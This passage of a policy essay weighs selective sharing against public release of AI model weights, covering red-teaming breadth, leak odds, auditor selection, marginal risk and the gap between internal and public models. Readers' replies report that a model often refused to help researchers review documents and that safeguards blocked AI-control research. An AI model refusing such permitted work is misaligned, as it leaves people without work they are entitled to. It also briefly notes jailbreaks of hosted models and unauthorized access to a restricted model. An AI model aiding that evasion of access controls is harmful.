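| 10 chosen teams with ordinary access | 2% | 18% |
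| 200 teams after a public release | 2% | 98% |
| 10 chosen teams with deeper access | 20% | 89% |

Deeper access makes up for most of the disadvantage of having ten teams instead of 200. Each of the ten would need a 33% chance of success to match the 200 exactly.

If each holder of the weights independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with ten holders and 87% with 200. So if a developer sent the weights to 200 carefully chosen teams to get the breadth of a public release, the weights would probably become public anyway. The developer could instead let the teams use a hosted model, so that none of them would hold a copy.

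These figures assume that teams search independently, but in practice teams often read the same papers and try the same methods. If the 200 teams use only 20 different approaches, and teams with the same approach all succeed or all fail, the chance of finding the flaw through public release drops from 98% to 33%.

A similar problem is that the chosen teams may all miss the same flaws. Suppose that half of a model's flaws appear only in languages that none of the ten teams speaks, and that each team has an independent 40% chance of finding each of the other flaws. Each team still finds 20% of all the flaws on average, but together they find about 99% of the second half and none of the first. That is about 50% of the flaws overall, compared with 89% if each team had an independent 20% chance of finding each flaw.

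The leak estimate is also too simple. A national laboratory probably protects its files better than a student does, and the risk grows with time. If the 1% is each holder's yearly risk, ten holders have a 26% chance of at least one leak within three years. Finding a flaw doesn't always help safety, because some of the people who search a public model want to exploit what they find.

In an early trial, OpenAI offered $20,000 of API credits in prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 entries. Seger and colleagues report that the entries seemed to contain few problems that OpenAI's own testers had not already found. This suggests that a large crowd can mostly repeat the work of a small expert team, at least when its members can only send prompts.

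Seger and colleagues expect open release to help more with complex problems, such as unintended abilities that appear only when someone modifies a model or connects it to other software. People sometimes discover these months after a release, and a developer can't choose the right experts for a problem nobody has thought of yet. Unselected users may also find a flaw without understanding it, like those who made ChatGPT repeat its training data and did not recognise the text. A useful system therefore needs both people who try unusual things and people who can explain the results.

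### Who chooses the researchers

A company that selects its own testers can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it and, as Seger and colleagues warn, pick an "easy" or "friendly" auditor. Outsiders can't always tell whether it has, since some companies don't name their testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Google DeepMind, which often mentions outside assessments without identifying who carried them out. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) found that decisions about who gets access to models were ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust.

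One proposal is for companies to publish their rules for access in advance. A company would test what each kind of user could do with each kind of access, then commit to conditions for granting or withdrawing it. Published rules would let a rejected researcher argue that the company had broken them, but the company would still write the rules and judge the application.

Other proposals would have someone other than the developer decide who gets access. Shevlane suggests a neutral third party, perhaps one that hosts models from many developers and has experts decide who gets access to what. This would also help university laboratories that can't afford to run their own secure service. Seger and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory audits, and suggest that a governing body with members from several sectors mediate research access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*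 proposes that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body sort systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier use, with stricter access rules at each tier.

IBBIS, which reviews applications for the Paraphrase Project's data, already acts as such a gatekeeper on a small scale. Governments are less obviously neutral, as the US order against foreign users of Anthropic's models showed. An independent body with published rules would probably be fairer than a company or a government, but it would need a way to make companies cooperate.

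Even well-established testers can lose access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let UK AISI test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute had found serious weaknesses in both companies' safeguards the year before, so a lack of competence is an unlikely reason.

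Researchers in poorer countries have even less influence. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* points out that large AI companies are concentrated in the West but deploy their systems worldwide, which can impose one set of cultural values on everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who suffer a technology's harms often notice problems that its developers miss. If companies mainly invite researchers they already know, they will leave out many of these people.

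Public release doesn't remove the inequality, because a free download is useless to someone who can't afford the hardware to run it. Seger and colleagues note that safety researchers outside the companies sometimes lack the necessary computers. A university in this position might gain more from hosted access and free credits than from the weights. But the developer has to invite it first, whereas a university with a modest budget can download a small open model without anyone's approval.

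### Does withholding prevent harm?

Harm from an open model matters to this argument only if it would not have happened otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues call this added risk "marginal risk". They say researchers estimating it should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the danger and the defences that exist without open models, and show what open models add. Researchers should then assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found that six left out at least part of this. Those six studies therefore could not show that open release made society less safe, though the omissions did not prove them wrong.

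Kapoor and colleagues applied the method and judged that open image models had considerably increased the production of fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune such a model on one person's photographs and run it on a phone or laptop. They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had other tools and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this.

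That second judgment was made in 2024, before models like Mythos Preview could find thousands of flaws. It also depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers. Publishing the weights of a model far better than anything else available would remove this advantage on the first day, while giving the model to defenders first would preserve it for a while. The marginal-risk method can therefore support selective sharing, although people often cite the paper in favour of openness.

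Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. If attackers can already jailbreak the hosted version, as UK AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5, publishing the weights adds less danger than it seems to, although the company can then no longer respond to the attack. Seger and colleagues suggest that if a developer has to keep adding safeguards while it hosts the model during a staged release, it should expect problems from publishing the weights, because users could remove those safeguards.

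Someone else may also rebuild what a company withholds, as the group at Brown University did with GPT-2. Rebuilding a modern model costs far more. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2, while running it cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, even the lower sum would pay for 48 years of continuous use. If the weights are withheld, a small criminal group would have to pay for training as well as for running the model. A rival company or a government that can pay for its own training won't be stopped, though withholding the weights mainly gives defenders more time to prepare for them.

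Selective sharing can also fail before anyone rebuilds the model. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI systems.

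The group used the model regularly for about two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. This was a serious failure of vetting, since none of them had been through Anthropic's selection. But it was less serious than the LLaMA leak because they apparently could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

### The model access gap

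The debate has so far been about models as things to study. Researchers now also use them to do research, and a group with a weaker model may work more slowly. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a laboratory's employees can use and what outside safety groups can use. It argues that closing this gap could help outside groups more than hiring ten times as many people.

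The essay lists five possible causes, starting with the one judged likely to matter most. A company may never release its best model, or may release it months after employees start using it. According to the essay, public models will probably lag three to six months behind internal ones. A company may also add safeguards that block outsiders' work, charge too much, limit how often outsiders can use the model, or refuse to let them fine-tune it.

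A lag of a few months matters more if progress is speeding up. The essay illustrates this with projections from a forecasting model by the AI Futures project. The figures show how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it:

| Date | With the best internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
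| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, insiders would be working about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders with a three-month lag, and by May 2029 about 20 times as fast. The ratio would stay the same under steady exponential growth, so the argument depends on the growth rate increasing. According to the essay itself, the table probably overstates the gap, since AI helps less with much of outside groups' work than with software. The dates and multipliers are also too speculative to plan around precisely.

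Several readers raised doubts in replies to the essay. One asked how companies could keep increasing their revenue without selling better models. The essay had called it plausible that models of Mythos's class would be the last that anyone could buy, and its author then put the chance at perhaps 10%. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public soon afterwards, which supports that reader's doubt.

Later reports suggest otherwise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that some staff thought the companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says these models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. If so, a substantial gap already exists between unreleased and public models, though because of safety concerns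 rather than a lack of customers.

Readers also disputed the essay's view that safeguards were not yet hindering outside researchers. One wrote that cyber safeguards had recently been a "huge issue" for a team researching how to control AI systems. Another, who does strategy research, said Anthropic's Fable 5 had often refused even to help review documents. Vetted users can apply for fewer cyber restrictions, but one reader knew of no similar scheme for AI research.

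Another reply was that using a model is different from studying it. Researchers studying a model need to be able to fine-tune it and access its internals, while those using it to help with research mainly need the strongest version with few refusals. A group may have one kind of access without the other. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release, but that doesn't mean METR could use the model to speed up its own work.

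According to the essay, better security probably wouldn't earn outside groups access, because Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners for the importance of their software rather than their security. A small safety group could spend heavily on security and still not qualify.

If the essay is right, public release can't close the gap either, because the public gets each model too late, if at all. Outside safety groups would need broader selective sharing than companies now offer, since most existing schemes admit people only to test a model or to defend important software. The argument is strongest for a few groups whose work plainly depends on the newest models. It is weaker for the essay's long list of possible recipients, from grant-makers to researchers working on brain uploads, because each added recipient makes a leak or misuse more likely.

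### Four functions of public release

**Finding flaws.** Selective sharing can uncover many of a model's flaws, and before launch it is the only way outsiders can look for them. Giving a few teams deep access and rewarding anyone who reports a problem in the public product would probably catch most of the flaws that people know how to look for. These measures are less likely to catch flaws that appear when someone modifies a model for an unexpected purpose. Researchers can learn a good deal about those flaws from smaller open models, but some abilities appear only in the largest models.

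Publishing something dangerous tends to help defenders more than attackers if attackers could easily have found it anyway, many people can work on a solution, and the solution is effective and easy to distribute. Seger and colleagues take these conditions from work by Shevlane and Dafoe. Disclosing flaws in ordinary software often meets these conditions, since a patch usually removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

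Selective sharing works best when developers can fix a flaw and users will install the fix, and AI models meet these conditions less often than other software. Developers may not understand why a model misbehaves, and a fix may work only some of the time. Users also have less reason to install it. Someone who wants an image generator to produce nudes will keep the old version if the new one refuses. Selective sharing has an advantage with hosted models, because the developer can update them for everyone at once. It also worked well for DNA screening, where a fairly small number of companies could make the repair. It works less well when the defenders are thousands of volunteers who were overlooked when the research was shared.

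**Checking claims** is the hardest function of public release to replace, because under selective sharing a company controls the evidence for its own claims. Researchers exposed the weaknesses of tamper-resistant training by attacking open models without asking anyone. Inside OpenAI, Apollo must work within agreed limits, and thezvi notes that OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence behind its conclusions. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

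Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, which makes their results harder to compare. A legal right of access and a firm right to publish would solve much of this. Without them, a company can end an investigation that is going badly for it, which it can't do once its critics have the weights.

Selective sharing is a poor substitute for public release when the goal is to spread AI's benefits, because it excludes most people by design. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and that developers can adapt open models to languages the original company neglected. They also value open models for letting others decide how a model should behave, a power that the developer of a closed model keeps for itself.

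Shevlane disputes part of this, arguing that an open release lets everyone use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. It may also help the powerful most. Employers, for example, can install AI surveillance systems to watch their employees, who can't do the same to them. He would rather have governments or other public bodies set the rules for access. That could make a company's decisions more accountable, but it would not give the hospital a model to run on its own computers.

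Some benefits of an AI model can reach people who don't have access to it. Business Today reports that one option under consideration is to offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Mathematicians anywhere can check and use a published proof, whichever model produced it. A doctor who needs a model to work through a patient's records gains much less from such restricted access.
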